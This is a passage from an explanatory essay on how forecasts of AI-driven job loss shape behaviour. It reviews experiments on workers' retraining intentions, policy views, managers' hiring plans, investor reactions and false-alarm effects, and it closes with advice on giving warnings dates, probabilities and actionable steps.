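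The different messages may explain the disagreement. Workers told that machines can do 70 percent of their tasks can learn to do the other 30 percent better, but being told that you will probably lose your job suggests no particular course. German workers also have more help. Most training there takes place inside companies, and since 2020 the Federal Employment Agency has been able to pay up to the full cost of longer courses for people whose occupations technology can replace.

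Even in Germany, the people who received the information were no more likely than the others to ask for details of training programs and ways to pay for them. Asking was the closest thing to action that Lergetporer and colleagues measured. Three in four respondents already agreed that training was useful for keeping up with change. A warning does not remove their main reasons for not training, which were money (45 percent), lack of support from their employer (45 percent) and time (35 percent).

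### Policy views

Zhang's earlier paper, *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), found no effect on policy views. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that, in three experiments, Americans remained opposed to trade and immigration after learning that automation was a greater threat to jobs. They also did not become more supportive of retraining programs, and neither did the people who read the 2026, 2030 and 2060 forecasts five years later.

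Golin and Rauh probably got a different result because they compared each person's own estimate with the number they showed. People who saw a probability at least 50 points higher than their own guess favored an average tax rate about 4 points higher, wanted a basic income more than twice as large, and were more likely to say they would join a union. It took a very large surprise to produce these changes, and a public warning that confirms what most listeners expect does not surprise them.

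The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to act from 64 to about 71 percent, but it also included a politician's promise to act, which may have caused the increase. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for redistribution and education policies by similar amounts, which suggests that reading anything about the subject makes people slightly more open to such policies.

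Reassurance reduced demand for government help among people already optimistic about technology and slightly increased it among neutral people, who perhaps thought a manageable problem was worth addressing. These effects canceled out in the average, so a finding of "no change" can hide real changes within groups.

People also act much less often than they say they will. In the three-country survey, almost 43 percent said they would sign an online petition about AI, but around 3 percent did, about one-fourteenth as many. If people followed through on retraining at the same rate, the 4.6-point rise in intentions to retrain in Germany would mean about 0.3 points more people in training. The true rate is probably higher, because training benefits a person more than signing a petition does, but nobody has measured it.

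### Choosing a degree or a career

Neither reassurance nor a personal probability of job loss made experienced workers significantly more or less willing to change occupation. Students might respond more, since they haven't yet spent years learning a trade. In *Opening the Black Box of College Major Choice*, Ersoy and Speer (2022) gave students several kinds of information about majors. Learning that a major's graduates were more likely to find work attracted students to it, while learning about earnings had no effect. A warning that jobs will disappear is therefore the kind of news that should influence them.

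Some students say concern about AI has affected their choice of studies. *College students wary of the job market are changing course* (Gecker and Sanders, 2026) describes Josephine Timperman of Miami University in Ohio, who chose business analytics to gain niche skills and now finds that AI can easily automate the basic ones. In a Computing Research Association survey in the fall of 2025, 62 percent of university computing departments reported that undergraduate enrollment had fallen.

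This is weak evidence about the effect of warnings, because hiring of young programmers had already slowed, and students who had never heard of Amodei had good reason to look elsewhere. Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI* does not find students avoiding AI-exposed degrees in general. It suggests that they can't yet tell from the job market which degrees to avoid, and that courses may change to teach skills that complement AI. Students could be leaving computer science without avoiding exposed degrees in general if they are moving to other exposed subjects, such as finance.

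Several new studies should provide better evidence. Chuan et al. (2026), in *Adapting to AI*, plan to tell some undergraduates how AI has changed various occupations and then track their actual courses, majors and later jobs. *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, an experiment in China, is due to finish at the end of 2026. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered in June, offers participants a real chance to sign up for training.

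### Forecasts that help to bring about what they predict

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers hear a rumor that it is failing and withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Forecasts of AI job losses could come true in the same way if employers who believe them cut jobs. In the survey of executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, ten times as many had made large cuts in anticipation of AI as had made them because of AI already in use.

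In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues showed about 2,000 managers in the US and Britain one of three short videos, on AI's effect on productivity, its potential to displace workers, or AI companies in general (*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2025). The productivity video had no significant average effect, probably because most managers already thought well of AI. The displacement video lowered managers' intentions to hire and keep staff by 0.2 standard deviations, which put 58 percent of those who saw it below the average for managers who saw the general video.

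The warning also reduced managers' plans to adopt AI, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, even though it made them more likely to shrink their teams. Shrinking teams would help the forecast come true, but adopting less AI would help prevent it. Merritt and colleagues think the managers were pulling back in general. If so, a warning could lead to job losses even at firms where AI does no additional work. However, the managers came from an online panel and reported their intentions minutes after watching a video.

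Workers' fear could have a similar effect through their spending. Hartley and colleagues cite several studies which found that people spend less when they expect to be laid off, even if they never are. Suppose a fifth of households, worried about AI, cut their spending by 5 percent. Total consumer spending would fall by 1 percent, and the businesses that lost those sales would need fewer staff.

Investors can react to a warning within a day. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a scenario set in June 2028 in which AI had pushed US unemployment above 10 percent. Citrini said it was not a prediction. On the next trading day, shares fell in companies the scenario named, including DoorDash and American Express, and the US market lost about 1 percent. President Trump had announced higher tariffs that weekend, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall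 the scenario caused. But people evidently trade on warnings even when they are presented as scenarios, and a company whose shares have fallen is under more pressure to cut costs.

Warnings can also prompt employers to prepare. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), German tax-advisory firms that received information about automation were about 5 points more likely to plan further training for their staff, from a base of 76 percent. Tax advisers may simply differ from managers in other fields, but the messages they received also differed. The tax advisers were told what machines could do in their profession, while the managers were told about workers losing their jobs.

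### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also prompt people to prevent what it predicts. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 could kill about 510,000 people in Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything to stop it. Britain went into lockdown a week later, and far fewer people died in the following months. Critics then cited the 510,000 as a failed prediction, even though it was an estimate of what could happen without any response.

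The same could happen with jobs. If warnings led Congress to pass wage insurance and employers to retrain their staff, and unemployment in 2030 was 5 percent as a result, the warnings might look foolish. A forecaster can guard against this by stating the condition in advance, for example, "unemployment will reach 10 percent unless governments and employers do these things." If they do them, a lower rate doesn't make the forecast wrong.

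Anyone whose warning was wrong could make this defense too, so it should require proof that people prepared. If unemployment is low in 2030 and Congress has passed none of the measures that Anthropic and others proposed, the warnings deserve little credit.

### False alarms and late alarms

False alarms cause some people needless distress. According to Hartley and colleagues, psychiatrists have proposed the term "AI Replacement Dysfunction" for anxiety, depression and fears of becoming irrelevant, though the existence of a term doesn't show how common the problem is. Other people may give up a career that would have lasted, as radiology has.

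Acting on a false alarm can do harm too. In 1976 the US government feared a flu pandemic like that of 1918 and vaccinated about 45 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine probably caused several hundred cases of a paralyzing nerve disorder.

A late warning gives people less time to prepare, but the experiments suggest that few individuals would use the extra time. Amodei's case for warning early therefore depends more on governments and employers, which can build unemployment systems and training schemes that no worker can build alone.

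The best choice for an individual depends on how likely they are to lose their job and how much time a precaution takes. Suppose a course takes 100 hours and would save 1,000 hours of unemployment if the person's job disappeared. It is worth taking if the chance of losing the job is above 10 percent. Leaving the occupation might take 4,000 hours and save 5,000, which makes sense only above 80 percent. The average US worker estimates the chance at 20 percent over the next two years, which is high enough to justify the course but not leaving the occupation.

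Weather research offers mixed evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), studied South Carolina coast residents whom officials had told to evacuate for two hurricanes in 1996 that came ashore in North Carolina instead. The false alarms had little influence on residents' decisions about leaving. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, however, found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent.

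People may be more forgiving of false hurricane warnings because they can watch the storm approach on television and see that it only just missed them. A warning about jobs is more like a tornado warning, since someone whose job survives can't see how close it came to disappearing. People also find out within days whether a weather warning was right, so they learn how reliable the forecasters are. By the time a five-year forecast about jobs fails, listeners may have forgotten who made it, or may distrust every expert on the subject equally.

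### Dates, probabilities and something to do

A date tells people how long they have to prepare. But naming the nearest possible year to get attention seems to be a mistake. It did not raise concern in Menon and Zhang's experiment, and it makes the forecast more likely to fail early. A range with a most likely year would be more honest.

Adding a probability seems to help people trust a warning that sometimes proves wrong. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Participants followed advice less when it had often been a false alarm, but modestly reducing the false alarms made little difference. When participants saw the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more and made better decisions. This may not fully apply to warnings about job loss,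 because participants had many nights to learn from and a worker usually has only one career.

Third, a warning needs to include a step that the listener can take. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined the results of more than 100 studies of frightening messages, mostly about health. The messages worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger. The German experiment fits this, since information about tasks made people more willing to train, and Germany subsidizes training.

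A better warning to a junior accountant might therefore be: "There is about a 30 percent chance that firms will hire half as many junior accountants in 2030 as they do now. Learning to check AI-prepared accounts is the best protection we know of, and this free course teaches it." The numbers are invented. An AI developer could estimate what AI will be able to do, but it would need employers to say how many accountants they expect to hire, and someone to pay for the course.
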